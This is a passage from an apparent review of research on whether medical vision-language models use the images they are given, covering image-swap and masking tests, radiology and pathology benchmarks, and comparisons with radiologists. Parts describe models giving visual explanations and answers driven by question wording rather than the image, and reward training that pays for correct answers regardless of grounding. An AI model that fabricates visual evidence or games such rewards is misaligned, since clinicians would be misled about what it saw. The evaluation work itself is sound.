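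High accuracy doesn't show that a model used the image. MedGemma-27B-text, which receives no image, outscored two systems that do. Because it answered Yes to 92.6% of the questions about findings, it scored 91.8% on the 452 questions where every finding is present, 4.5 points more than Gemma-4-26B. On the 1,400 questions where the findings are present about half the time, answering Yes so often lowered its score to 46.4%, less than the 53.6% it would have scored by always answering No.

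On the 1,976 questions whose correct answer depends on the radiograph, however, every system that used the image had higher balanced accuracy than the text-only control, Gemma-4-26B by 10.4 points and MedGemma-1.5-4B by 4.6. These gains were modest and didn't extend to checking reports. On the questions about report sentences, Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3-VL-32B were about 29 points more accurate than the control but less than one point better in balanced accuracy. Most of the sentences contained an error, so answering No more often was enough to raise accuracy.

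Image use also varies by finding. Under the opposite-label swap, the four systems that use the image changed 66.7% to 91.6% of their correct answers on pneumonia and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material). On atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung), three of the four changed 2.3% to 5.7%. A single rate for a system can therefore hide findings on which it hardly responds to the image.

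These results probably understate what the VLMs can do under better conditions. The team showed them radiographs at 224 by 224 pixels, a size at which each image added only 66 tokens to Qwen3-VL-32B's prompt. The thin lung edge of a pneumothorax could easily disappear at that resolution. The models also had to answer in a single word, without reasoning first. The team tested no closed frontier models, but an evaluator could run the swaps on one, since the method requires only image labels and the model's answers.

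An earlier version from June 2026 made broader claims. Lotfinia and colleagues tested nine systems, including GPT-5, on 2,575 questions, and the only swap they used was the same-label one. They treated answers that stayed the same after the swap as ones the model could have reached from its priors, given any compatible image. But the correct answer is the same for both radiographs, so an unchanged answer is weak evidence either way. The current version addresses this by adding the opposite-label swap, and it bases the categories on the two swaps together instead of on occlusion and the same-label swap. It leaves out GPT-5 because the confidence analysis needs token probabilities and the team wanted fixed settings for every run.

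The June version also reported that a text-only model scored within 5.7 points of the best multimodal system and that its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from a radiologist's. On the current questions, that gap is 14.1 points, and the comparison with radiologists no longer supports the claim of indistinguishable accuracy.

### The comparison with radiologists

Two radiologists read 200 of the radiographs, half with the finding in question and half without it. They scored 86.0% and 82.0%, and both were significantly more accurate than every system, which scored between 50.0% and 73.0%. The systems that use the image found roughly as many of the present findings as the radiologists did, but they also answered Yes for 40% to 49% of the radiographs that didn't show the finding.

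A second set of 80 radiographs contains only cases with the finding, and the team deliberately included many that the VLMs had answered incorrectly. The majority answer of three radiologists scored 76.3%. The text-only control scored 83.8%, and LLaVA-Med-7B scored 100% by answering Yes every time. Because a model can outscore radiologists on such a set without using the image, any claim that a model matches them must also be tested on cases without the finding.

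The comparison with radiologists has limits. The two radiologists agreed on 81% of the balanced set, and the answers counted as correct come from software that extracts labels from written reports. The radiologists saw the images at 512 by 512 pixels, so some of their advantage may come from the higher resolution.

### Covering part of the image

Swaps change the whole radiograph, so to test whether an answer depends on a particular region, the team covered parts of the image with a black rectangle. They used the 452 questions for which a radiologist had already drawn a box around the finding. The target mask covers the box. The corner mask covers an equal area in a distant corner. The matched mask covers an equal area at a comparable place in the chest, usually the mirror image of the box on the other side.

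The *causal grounding rate* is the share of correct Yes answers that change when a mask covers the target. As with the swaps, the team subtracts the share that change when the mask covers another part of the image.

| System | Changed, marked region covered | Changed, matched region covered | Changed, corner covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 33.5% | 15.3% | 5.6% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 29.8% | 9.6% | 3.0% |
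| Qwen3-VL-32B | 17.5% | 13.5% | 9.8% |
| RAD-DINO classifier | 6.3% | 2.8% | 0.9% |

Covering the marked region changed more answers than covering any other region of the same size, and the difference is statistically reliable for all four models. For Qwen3-VL-32B, however, the difference between the target mask and the matched mask is only 4 points. Most of its answers that changed under the target mask may have changed because there was a black box somewhere in the chest, rather than because the marked region was hidden.

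The corner mask makes the systems look better than the matched mask does, because a black box over a blank corner disturbs very little. The matched mask can make them look worse than they are when a finding affects both lungs, because the mirrored box can hide real evidence. Pulmonary edema, for example, is fluid that often spreads through both lungs, and the three VLMs kept only 42% to 67% of their correct edema answers under the matched mask.

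The classifier's results show why the causal grounding rate shouldn't be read as a measure of image use. The classifier receives no text and has the highest premium under the swaps, yet it changed only 6.3% of its answers when the mask covered the marked region. It must have found enough evidence elsewhere in the radiograph. Some of that evidence is legitimate. In 176 of the 452 cases, the finding had more than one box and the mask covered only one of them. A large effusion can also shift the heart, and edema changes the look of both lungs. Other evidence, such as a drain, would be a shortcut. The mask test can't distinguish legitimate evidence from shortcuts, because both stay visible outside the masked region.

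The boxes are also less exact than the method needs. Two radiologists rated 120 of them. One judged that only 58 covered the main location of the finding, and the other judged that only 47 did. They accepted every box for an enlarged heart and almost none for edema.

The most useful check on these rates is a comparison with radiologists given the same masks. On 100 radiographs that showed the finding, one radiologist changed 38.4% of their correct answers when the marked region was black, and the other changed 13.3%. The three VLMs fell in between, at 20.5% to 27.7%. On the 50 radiographs whose boxes the first radiologist rated as accurate, the two radiologists changed 62.2% and 24.4%. So one experienced radiologist kept about three quarters of their correct answers even when the main location of the finding was hidden.

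This is partly because the team asked the readers to judge from the rest of the image when a rectangle hid the region they needed. In addition, black rectangles appeared only on radiographs that showed the finding. Nobody told the readers this, but one who noticed it could have kept answering Yes. So there is no single rate that a well-grounded system should reach, and 100% would be a strange goal. A system whose rate falls between those of two radiologists may still be using different evidence than they do.

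High confidence can't be used as a sign that a correct answer came from the marked region. Qwen3-VL-32B assigned an average probability of 82.3% to the correct answers that changed under the target mask and 93.5% to those that didn't. The other systems that use the image followed the same pattern. This is partly expected, because a smaller shift in probability is enough to change an answer that starts just above 50%.

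### Erasing the finding instead of covering it

A black rectangle is an unusual thing to see on a radiograph, and some answers may change because of the rectangle itself. *Counterfactual Anatomy-guided Spatial-Temporal Decoding for Annotation-Free Hallucination Mitigation in Medical VLMs* (2026) uses milder forms of occlusion, blurring a region or filling it with its average brightness. It also measures the effect more finely, as

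log P(answer | original image, question) − log P(answer | occluded image, question)

This can detect an effect too small to change a Yes to a No, but it needs access to the model's token probabilities.

*Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models* (Gurram, 2026) uses inpainting software to replace a lesion with plausible tissue. For comparison, the same software makes an edit of the same shape elsewhere in the same image and leaves the lesion alone. A grounded model should report the lesion as absent after the first edit and present after the second. The main measure is how much more often a model denies the lesion or refers the case to a human after the first edit than after the second. As with the swap specificity premium, a model that always gives the same answer scores zero.

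When an evaluator swaps the whole image, a model may react to the image's general appearance. The two edits address this weakness by keeping almost everything about the patient the same. Gurram applied them to 219 lesions in colonoscopy images, chest X-rays, breast ultrasound and CT and MRI scans, and tested nine recent frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. The models answered 83% to 89% of the questions correctly when the lesion was still there, but they also reported 41% to 62% of the lesions that the software had erased. All nine responded to the lesion to some extent, since they denied its presence 27 to 47 percentage points more often when it was erased than after the other edit.

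The high rate of false reports would be alarming if the edits had fully removed the lesions, but they may not have. Gurram had two trainee physicians read a sample of the images without knowing which ones the software had edited. They couldn't tell edited images from unedited ones, which suggests that the inpainting looked natural. But when they read images from which the finding had been erased, they still reported it 54.7% of the time, about as often as the models did. Either the edits left traces of the disease, or the physicians, like the models, tended to find what they were asked about.

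The physicians' readings supported the claim that the lesion was gone only in colonoscopy, where the frontier models still reported 45% of the erased polyps. This is Gurram's most convincing result, and the models are much newer than those in the chest radiograph audit. The work is a preprint, and Gurram, its only author, built one of the models it compares. His model reported only 1% of the erased polyps, but he had trained it on images with similar edits.

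All of these tests use short questions with one correct answer, while radiologists mostly write reports. *Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the idea to longer text. For each phrase in a model's response, a program tries to locate the region of the image that the phrase describes, disrupts that region and runs the model again with the same question. If the model repeats the phrase unchanged, the phrase may not have depended on that region. The procedure needs no reference report, so it could run on a new patient's scan. However, it relies on the program finding the right region. When the program finds none, it disrupts the entire image, which has the same problems as removing the image altogether.

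## Findings misread when the image is present

A model can depend on the image and still read it wrongly. In the audit by Lotfinia and colleagues, for example, models raised many false alarms on simple yes-or-no questions about common findings. Models make more mistakes on hard cases, although the newest ones make far fewer than those of a year ago.

### Radiology's Last Exam

For *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) collected 50 difficult cases, each a single image from which an expert should be able to name the disease. The images were 24 CT scans, 13 MRI scans and 13 X-rays. Every image came with the same prompt, which asked for one diagnosis on one line. The prompt had no case description or answer options, so the text couldn't reveal the diagnosis.

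Four board-certified radiologists averaged 83%, with a partly correct diagnosis counting as half. Of the five frontier models, GPT-5 did best with 30%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 29%, o3 with 23%, Grok-4 with 12% and Claude Opus 4.1 with 1%. Longer reasoning hardly helped GPT-5, which scored 25% through the API at its lowest reasoning setting and 26% at its highest, which took about six times as long.

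Two months after publishing these results, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues reported in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) that Gemini 3 Pro had scored 51% through its web interface and averaged 57% over three runs through the API. The cases are private, so the model is unlikely to have seen the answers in training.

The comparison with trainees is less reliable than the title suggests, because their scores are inconsistent. The original paper reports that its four trainees scored 45% overall, but 57% on CT, 58% on MRI and 53% on X-rays, which average 56% when weighted by the number of cases. If the breakdown is right, Gemini 3 Pro roughly matched the trainees.

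Version 2.0 followed in 2026 with 200 cases and 16 models. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, each answer now comes with a confidence rating from 0 to 4, and a model may abstain by answering "I don't know". A high-confidence answer earns full points if it is correct and loses as many if it is wrong, while abstaining scores zero.

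The maximum is 2,000 points, or ten per case. Suppose a model answers all 200 cases with full confidence and gets 120 right. It earns 1,200 points, loses 800 and ends with 400. A second model also gets 120 right but abstains on 40 of the other 80 cases. It loses only 400 points and ends with 800, twice the first model's score. Answering with full confidence raises the expected score only when the answer is more likely to be right than wrong.

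The radiologists scored 988.7 and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. The gap in raw accuracy was much smaller, and Gemini 3 Pro nearly matched the radiologists. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was best at recognising which cases to pass to a human. The open-weight and medical models answered almost every case and were often wrong, usually with medium or high confidence. The Decoder, citing the research team, reports that several models would have scored much better if they had abstained more often.

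The two versions use different sets of cases, so their scores don't form a single trend. Still, the best models have clearly come much closer to radiologists in naming the disease, though they remain further behind on a score that also penalises confident mistakes.

### Small and faint findings

Some findings are hard to read because little of their detail is left by the time the image reaches the language model. Shrinking a chest radiograph that covers 350 mm of the patient to 448 pixels across leaves 448 ÷ 350 = 1.28 pixels per millimetre. A lung nodule 4 mm wide then spans about 5 pixels and fills about a tenth of the area of one 14 × 14-pixel patch.

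The table repeats the calculation for a square image at other sizes. The last row is close to what a digital X-ray detector records.

| Image width in pixels | Width of a 4 mm nodule | Width of one patch in the patient | Number of patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224 | 2.6 pixels | 21.9 mm | 256 |
| 448 | 5.1 pixels | 10.9 mm | 1,024 |
| 896 | 10.2 pixels | 5.5 mm | 4,096 |
| 2,688 | 30.7 pixels | 1.8 mm | 36,864 |

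Doubling the width of the image quadruples the number of patches, so developers shrink images or merge patches. If a model merges patches until each visual token covers 56 by 56 pixels, the nodule fills less than 3% of a token's square even in an image 896 pixels wide. The encoder may still pass on a trace of the nodule, so the model won't necessarily miss it. Radiologists also often miss nodules this small on plain radiographs. A hairline fracture can be less than a millimetre wide, which is about one pixel in an image 448 pixels wide.

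Several current models reduce the problem. Qwen3-VL accepts images of different sizes instead of shrinking them all to one size, and InternVL3.5 cuts a large image into tiles of 448 by 448 pixels and encodes each tile separately. MedGemma resizes images to 896 by 896 pixels. The benefit depends on the size of the images the user supplies, and the radiographs in the audit by Lotfinia and colleagues were too small for Qwen3-VL to benefit.

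Models also miss findings that are large enough to see. In one RadLE case, radiologists could plainly see that the lower end of the tube from the left kidney had ballooned into the bladder. GPT-5 missed this, reported multiple cysts in two normal kidneys, and diagnosed polycystic kidney disease.

In *RadSight*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) tried to find where such errors begin by simplifying the task in steps. When medical VLMs wrote poor reports on CT scans, the team asked them directly whether a disease was present. The models got that wrong too, and they still failed when asked for the location, size and shape of the abnormality. Liu and colleagues conclude that the trouble lies largely in perception, since poor report writing can't explain a wrong answer to a short question. That is plausible, but measuring a lesion isn't always easier than recognising a disease. The team also had a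 reason to favour this explanation, because it was introducing a model trained specifically on such details.

### Left, right and relative position

On a standard frontal chest radiograph, the patient's left side appears on the viewer's right. A model that describes a collapsed lung correctly but names the wrong side could lead a doctor to treat the healthy lung.

In *Your other Left!* (2025), Wolf and colleagues asked models where structures in medical images lie relative to each other. GPT-4o, Llama 3.2, Pixtral and JanusPro all failed. Placing letters, numbers or coloured markers on the structures helped only moderately. The results suggest that the models relied more on where organs usually lie than on the image. This gives the right answer for most patients, but not for those with unusual anatomy or organs displaced by disease.

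Newer models do much better at naming the side of a finding. In *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*, Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) tested several on 534 multiple-choice questions of this kind, where guessing would score 33.3%. GPT-5.4 scored 88.2%, the company's own Harrison.Rad 1.5 85.4%, Gemini 3 Flash 80.0% and Claude Opus 4.7 77.3%, so even the best of these models was wrong on about one question in eight. The test had no text-only control, so the wording of the questions may have helped. Wolf and colleagues tested a different task, relating two structures, so these results don't contradict theirs.

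A model can also identify the correct side but misidentify the structure. In another RadLE case, GPT-5 recognised a cyst in the middle of the chest but failed to place it inside the right atrium, a chamber of the heart.

### Findings that are absent

"Pleural effusion" (fluid around the lung) and "no pleural effusion" differ by one word but have opposite meanings. A radiology report has to be as reliable when it rules out an effusion as when it describes one.

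*Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud et al., 2025) tested models on about 79,000 examples from photographs, videos and medical images. The models often did no better than chance at choosing the right caption when some captions described something as absent. Most of these models, such as CLIP, match images with captions and don't write text, so the result doesn't carry over directly to the VLMs discussed here, although many of those use image encoders trained in the same way. Further training on captions with negation improved the results considerably, which suggests that ordinary captions are part of the cause, because they seldom mention what is missing. Recognizing absence also matters in driving, where a planner needs to know that a crossing is clear.

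Common ways of scoring reports can hide these errors. Mall and colleagues describe a chest X-ray with a small effusion on the right. MedGemma-27B reported no effusions, while Harrison.Rad 1.5+, a version that can also consult the company's other models, reported small effusions on both sides. A clinician judged the first report unacceptable and the second acceptable. BERTScore, a widely used measure of how similar two texts are in meaning, gave them 0.843 and 0.855, so a developer who relied on it would hardly notice that one report had denied the finding.

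Deciding whether an X-ray is normal appears to be especially hard for general models. On 1,053 questions of this kind, GPT-5.4 scored 70.6%, Gemini 3 Flash 66.2% and Claude Opus 4.7 56.6%, where guessing gives 50%. GPT-5.4 scored higher, 77.6%, when choosing among four diagnoses, even though guessing there gives only 25%. In practice, a radiologist starts by deciding whether the X-ray is normal, without a list of diseases to choose from.

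### Stopping at the first finding

Radiologists know that finding one abnormality can make them stop looking for others, a habit they call satisfaction of search. Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, describe the same pattern in seven consumer AI systems, including ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. On an X-ray showing fractures of the thigh bone and the kneecap, only two systems identified both. On a hip X-ray, all seven missed a second, hidden fracture. The systems also missed subtle fractures on several other films.

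ClinEdge is a small test of 32 real cases, mostly orthopaedic X-rays. Anurag Sharma, an orthopaedic surgeon and co-author of the paper, chose the cases and graded the answers first, and a panel of 19 physicians reviewed the cases and grades. Systems passed 47 of 224 attempts (21%), and the best two passed 8 cases each. The differences between systems are too small to rank them.

Sharma selected cases he expected the systems to get wrong, so the 21% figure is weak evidence of everyday performance. No physicians took the test for comparison. The team has published only four cases and may charge developers for evaluation on the other 28, which gives it an interest in the benchmark seeming important.

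The team also concludes that a second company's system is rarely an independent check, because a majority of systems chose the same wrong option on 9 of the 11 multiple-choice questions. But several of the wrong options were answers that systems had given when asked the question in free form, which makes shared mistakes more likely. Over all 32 cases, the systems' errors overlapped, but less than the multiple-choice result suggests. Pairs of systems agreed on 74.4% of verdicts (both passed or both failed), compared with 66.8% expected if their failures were unrelated.

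Other evaluations also describe early stopping but don't say how often it happens. Datta and colleagues report that GPT-5 noticed a change in the pons, a part of the brainstem, and settled on a disease of the pons, but the patient had Joubert syndrome, a rare developmental disorder. Yang, Xuan and colleagues, in *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (2026), list early stopping among five typical failures, along with errors of perception and invented visual findings. They tested 15 models on 1,089 published case reports, revealing the history and images in stages. GPT-5, the most accurate, gave a completely correct diagnosis in 33.9% of cases. Llama 4 Scout was completely correct in 8.8% and partly correct in 54.4%. A partly correct diagnosis may mean that the model stopped too early or that it didn't know the exact disease.

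Sharma and colleagues propose a more direct measure, the share of expert-identified findings in an image that a model reports. A model that reports only one of two fractures scores 50%, even if it would correctly answer a benchmark question about that fracture.

### Answers that change with the question format

ClinEdge includes six scenarios in two versions, one with answer options and one without. The patient and the images were the same in both, but 16 of 42 verdicts differed between versions. In ten of these the system passed only without options, and in six it passed only with them. Each system answered each version once, so some of the differences may be ordinary variation between runs.

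*CaseScope* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) changes only the order of the options. Its main set has 436 cases from a teaching library for pathologists. Each case has several photographs of one stained tissue sample, usually from an overview to a close-up of the cells. The model chooses among ten diagnoses. The team asks each question ten times, rotating the list so that the correct answer appears once in every position, and counts a case as correct only if the model is right all ten times.

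The best open-weight model, Qwen3.5-9B, averaged 50.6% over the ten orders but answered only 17.9% of cases correctly in all ten. When a case counted only if the model was right in every order, the best proprietary result fell from 78.3% to 61.7%, and GPT-5.6-luna, the weakest of the four proprietary models, fell from 57.3% to 31.9%.

These scores needn't mean that the models were guessing. If Qwen3.5-9B had an independent 50.6% chance of being right every time, it would be right ten times running on only about one case in 900. It did so on more than one case in six, so it must know some cases well. On the remaining 82.1% of cases, its average accuracy was

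(50.6 − 17.9) ÷ 82.1 ≈ 40%

which is four times the 10% expected from guessing. One explanation is that the model often narrows the list to a few plausible diagnoses and then lets the order decide among them. Qwen3.5-9B ran with settings that always pick the most likely next token, so random sampling doesn't explain the changes.

The wrong answers fit this explanation. In 178 cases, the options included a look-alike, a disease that pathologists commonly confuse with the correct one. When the open models got these cases wrong, they chose a look-alike 26.6% of the time, compared with 14.7% if they had spread their errors evenly. The proprietary models did so 33.2% to 45.1% of the time. The proprietary models' mistakes were therefore closer to the correct diagnosis, but a look-alike can still need different treatment.

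Mistakes about whether a disease is malignant matter most. When asked to classify cases by malignancy, the proprietary models called 10.3% to 33.6% of cancers and *in situ* lesions (abnormal cells that haven't yet spread into surrounding tissue) benign or non-neoplastic. Qwen2-VL-7B, an older open model, made this mistake only 3.3% of the time, but it did so by calling 89.9% of the harmless cases malignant or borderline.

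CaseScope also tests whether models combine several views. For the open models, keeping only the closest view changed the share of cases answered correctly in all ten orders by between −7.1 and +2.1 points. Removing the single line naming the body part lowered that share for 25 of the 28 models, by up to 9.4 points. The extra photographs mattered more in a second set of 800 cases from published atlases. The team didn't run this test on the proprietary models.

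Proprietary models did well on a task that asks whether statements about the tissue are true. They judged 83.2% to 93.2% of the statements correctly, and having the images improved their accuracy by 10.2 to 19.5 points. The open models had a median accuracy of 62.0%, where guessing would give 50%. Proprietary models therefore seem to recognise much of the relevant detail, even though their choice of diagnosis can depend on the order in which the options are listed.

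### Specialist models and examination results

Models often do well on radiology examinations. In *LLMs perform well on Japanese radiology board exam*, Morton reports that o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of eight models and had improved greatly since the previous year. Datta and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o1 scored 59% on a radiology society's case-of-the-day questions and statistically matched expert radiologists. Yet o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 23% and 29% on RadLE. RadLE's cases were probably harder, and they came without the case histories and answer options that exam questions often include.

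Mall and colleagues found a similar contrast within one set of models. MedGemma-27B answered 79.3% of four-option diagnosis questions correctly, slightly more than GPT-5.4. In a simulated exam where models had to describe X-rays in their own words, MedGemma-27B's median score was 18 out of 125, and GPT-5.4's was 44.

Harrison.Rad 1.5, a model built only for radiology, did far better in that simulation of part of the exam that qualifies British radiologists. Its median score was 73.5, and Harrison.Rad 1.5+ reached 86.5. The average pass mark was about 73. Harrison.Rad 1.5+ passed 10 of 16 exam papers, while no model from outside the company passed any.

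An older form of the exam has 30 X-rays, about half of them normal, and requires at least 27 correct answers. Harrison.Rad 1.5 passed 24.3% of 70 such exams, and the general models passed none. The strict pass mark exaggerates the difference in accuracy. If errors are independent, a model that is right on 70% of X-rays would pass fewer than one exam in a hundred, while one that is right on 83% would pass more than one in five. The plus version passed 15.7% of the exams, fewer than the plain version, which the company attributes to the plus version's tendency to add detail even when the X-ray is normal.

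Harrison.ai ran these tests on its own product, wrote the simulated exams and used a language model to grade the written answers. It also restricted the competing models, running GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off and limiting Claude Opus 4.7 to 100 tokens, roughly 75 words, per answer. Switching off reasoning may matter little, since more reasoning hardly helped GPT-5 on RadLE, but the token limit could easily lower Claude's score when the task is to describe everything visible.

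Outside evaluations of the company's earlier model, Harrison.Rad 1, are more persuasive, although the details here come from the company's report. In a study in the *American Journal of Roentgenology*, radiologists from three medical centres each chose Harrison.Rad 1 more often than any other model. Its hallucination rate was 5.7%, compared with 10.8% for Gemini 2.5 and 53.8% for MedRAX, another medical system. In a separate evaluation by Mass General Brigham and the American College of Radiology, reviewers rated 65.4% of its reports clinically acceptable, compared with 79.6% of those written by radiologists. Training on millions of X-rays and reports evidently reduces these errors, though neither version is cleared for clinical use.

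Such scores may not carry over to hospitals. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* describes older radiology tools, built to detect specific findings, that outperformed radiologists on benchmarks but struggled to repeat those results in hospital conditions. Those tools aren't VLMs, but their developers also tested them on selected images before hospitals used them on unselected patients.

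## What reasoning text shows, and how training changes grounding

Most VLMs can explain their answers, so a doctor might hope to catch a misread image by checking the explanation. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine*, examined the explanations of GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that accepted images. They gave it 207 multiple-choice questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge, a diagnostic quiz. For each question, GPT-4V had to describe the image, recall relevant medical knowledge, and then reason towards an answer. Nine physicians, one for each specialty, graded the three parts.

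GPT-4V chose the right answer 81.6% of the time, and the physicians working without reference material did so 77.8% of the time. But in 35.5% of GPT-4V's correct answers, or about 60 of 169, the physicians found a flaw in at least one part of the explanation. The image description was flawed in 27.2% of the correct answers, the reasoning in 12.4% and the recalled knowledge in 8.9%. In one case GPT-4V correctly diagnosed malignant syphilis but didn't recognise that two skin lesions, seen from different angles, came from the same disease.

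Some of these flaws may be small, since the grading scheme had a middle category for minor omissions. Grading descriptions is also partly subjective. When a second physician graded 34 of the cases, agreement on the image descriptions was only moderate (0.47, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

A doctor using such a model would probably catch fewer flaws than these physicians, who had the official answer and explanation in front of them. Jin and colleagues also found that physicians who answered more of the questions correctly tended to find more flaws in GPT-4V's explanations. Each specialty had one physician, so differences between the questions could partly explain this pattern, but it still suggests that a reader who needs the model's help would have trouble checking its explanations.

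### Sound explanations without evidence of image use

Even a flawless explanation doesn't show that the model used the image. *Differentiating Ischemic From Nonischemic T-Wave Inversion Using a Multimodal Vision-Language Model* describes ECG-R1, a model that judges whether an abnormal wave on an ECG is due to poor blood flow to the heart. Two cardiologists reviewed 100 of its explanations without knowing the true diagnosis or the model's prediction, and found 88% clinically sound. The paper takes this as confirmation that valid clinical evidence drove the decisions.

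The review suggests that the explanations mostly fitted the ECGs. To show that the explanations depended on the ECGs, the team would have had to change an ECG and see whether its explanation changed. The text-only model that Asadi and colleagues trained on chest X-ray questions had never received an X-ray, yet some of its explanations were indistinguishable from the reference ones.

The ECG-R1 paper also tries to rule out shortcuts in the text by comparing the model with two that used only images. ECG-R1 was right 75.2% of the time and the better image-only model 62.2%. But ECG-R1 also receives clinical text, which could account for some or all of the difference. A text-only control is needed to measure how much the text contributes.

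### Visual claims with unchanged answers

*Beyond Accuracy* tests models' explanations by changing the image. It compares three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B: the original, one trained further on about 23,000 text-only medical questions, and one trained further on medical questions with images. Each version answered 100 questions from each of four benchmarks: PathVQA (pathology), PMC-VQA (many kinds of medical image), and SLAKE and VQA-RAD (both radiology). It answered every question three times, once with the real image, once with a plain grey image, and once with a "shuffled" image, which the paper describes as another image drawn at random from the same benchmark.

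A program then searched the explanations for visual claims, meaning statements that used the language of observation, such as "visible", "left" or "irregular", and added something that wasn't in the question. The *hallucinated visual reasoning rate* is the share of all responses that both contain a visual claim and have the same answer for the real and the shuffled image.

| Model | Accuracy | Responses with a visual claim | Claim and unchanged answer | Unchanged answers among responses with a claim |
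|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.5% | 68% | 38% | 54.5% |
| Trained on text | 56.2% | 74% | 40% | 53.4% |
| Trained on images and text | 58.8% | 70% | 43% | 60.9% |

The fourth column is the hallucinated visual reasoning rate. *When AI Doctors "See" What Isn't There*, Cohere Labs Community's summary of the work, presents this rate of 38 to 43% as a share of the claims, but the answer stayed the same in 53 to 61% of the responses that made a claim.

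The word "hallucinated" overstates what the rate measures. If a question asks whether the liver is normal and both images show a normal liver, a model that reads both correctly will give the same answer twice. On yes-or-no questions with balanced answers, a model that read every image correctly would keep its answer about half the time, as long as the question made sense for both images. This probably helps explain why the share of unchanged answers was lowest, at 40 to 48%, on PMC-VQA, whose questions have four options. It was 52 to 70% on the other three benchmarks, where many questions are yes-or-no. A model could also describe the second image accurately, reach the same answer, and still count as hallucinating, because the rate doesn't take into account whether the description changed. The team planned to check 50 wrong answers per model by hand, which would have helped settle this, but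 the paper doesn't report the results.

It is also somewhat unclear what the shuffled images were. A later paper by an overlapping team, *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, reports matching figures for the same three models but describes the shuffled image as the original cut into squares and rearranged. A rearranged image keeps its colours and textures, so an unchanged answer would be weaker evidence that the model had ignored the image.

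In at least one published example, the team did use a different image. They replaced an abdominal CT scan with a chest X-ray and asked whether the liver was normal. The version trained on images and text answered that this couldn't be determined from a chest X-ray. The version trained on text wrote that a chest X-ray gives no detailed view of the liver, but then described a liver of normal size and called it normal. A careful reader could catch that contradiction. But the same version had given a similar description and the same answer for the original CT scan, where nothing in the explanation would have made a reader suspicious.

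### Rewarding only the correct answer

Both further-trained versions were trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this method, the model writes several responses to a training question, a program compares each final answer with the reference answer, and training makes the responses with correct answers more likely. A correct answer earns the same reward whether the model got it from the image or from the wording of the question.

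Ahmed and colleagues describe the same weakness in standard training, where a model learns to predict reference answers. The best model that ignores the image has a higher loss (prediction error) than the best model that uses it. On average, the difference equals the information the image adds about the answer once the question is known. Suppose the wording of a yes-or-no question already makes the correct answer 95% likely. The remaining uncertainty is

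−0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.29 bits

compared with 1 bit when both answers are equally likely. Perfect image reading can therefore lower the loss on such questions by at most 0.29 bits on average. With a reward for correct answers, always giving the likelier answer would earn an average of 0.95 out of a possible 1, so reading the image could add at most 0.05.

Ahmed and colleagues also suspect that the image route has little error left to learn from, because the language model starts out well trained on text.

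The results in *Beyond Accuracy* only partly support the claim that this kind of training raises accuracy while weakening grounding. The version trained on images and text gained 2.3 points of accuracy, or about 9 of the 400 questions, but the later paper reports that this gain isn't statistically significant. The same version changed its answer for 39.8% of the shuffled images, compared with 48.2% for the original model. By a rough calculation, that difference of about 34 answers is larger than chance would usually produce. But the version whose extra training used only text changed 50.0% of its answers, slightly more than the original.

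A model that changes fewer answers isn't necessarily using the image less. On VQA-RAD, the version trained on images and text changed only 29 of its 100 answers when the image was shuffled, while the original model changed 43. Yet shuffling cost the trained version 17 points of accuracy and the original only 9. If all 100 were yes-or-no questions, every changed answer went either from right to wrong or from wrong to right, which gives these counts:

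| Model | Changed answers | Right with real image, wrong with shuffled | Wrong with real image, right with shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 43 | 26 | 17 |
| Trained on images and text | 29 | 23 | 6 |

On this reading, the real image helped the trained version almost as often as it helped the original, and misled it much less often. The paper instead suggests that the trained version had become better at matching patterns in the text, but that can't explain the 17-point loss, because the text was the same for both images and the models ran without random sampling.

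In the paper's most striking result, the version trained on text scored 65% on PathVQA with shuffled images and 56% with the real ones. The team interprets this as the model doing better with the wrong image, but the result is uncertain. The test had only 100 questions, and the 95% confidence interval for the effect of the real image runs from a loss of 21 points to a gain of 5. Small samples affect all the single-benchmark results, and the three versions come from the same original model.

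### Training with similar images that have different answers

The later paper also tries to repair the problem with a model called CORAL, again based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. For each training question, the team searched for a hard negative, the most similar image they could find with a different reference answer. During training, the model answers the question for both images and earns

reward = 1 if the answer for the real image is correct + 0.5 if the two answers differ

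A model earns 1 if it guesses the correct answer from the question's wording and gives it for both images. It earns 1.5 if it answers the real image correctly and changes its answer for the hard negative. The second answer only has to be different, so a model also earns the extra 0.5 if it changes to another wrong answer. The two reference answers may also belong to different questions, as in the team's image-swap test, and the reward can then favour a wrong answer for the hard negative.

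*Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* compares CORAL with the original model on the same 400 questions:

| Measure | Original | CORAL |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the real image | 56.5% | 63.3% |
| Accuracy with no image | 34.5% | 50.8% |
| Wrong with the real image, right with the shuffled one | 14.0% | 6.0% |
| Right with the real image, wrong with no image | 22.0% | 12.5% |
| Same answer after shuffling | 51.8% | 69.8% |

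The gain in accuracy is statistically significant, though the 95% interval is wide, from under 1 to 12.5 points. The other main result is that the rate of wrong-to-right changes fell from 14.0% to 6.0%, which the team regards as a reduction in visual hallucination. Part of this fall occurs because the model changes fewer answers overall (last row of the table) and so has fewer chances to go from wrong to right. But even among changed answers, the share that went from wrong to right fell from about 29% to 20%.

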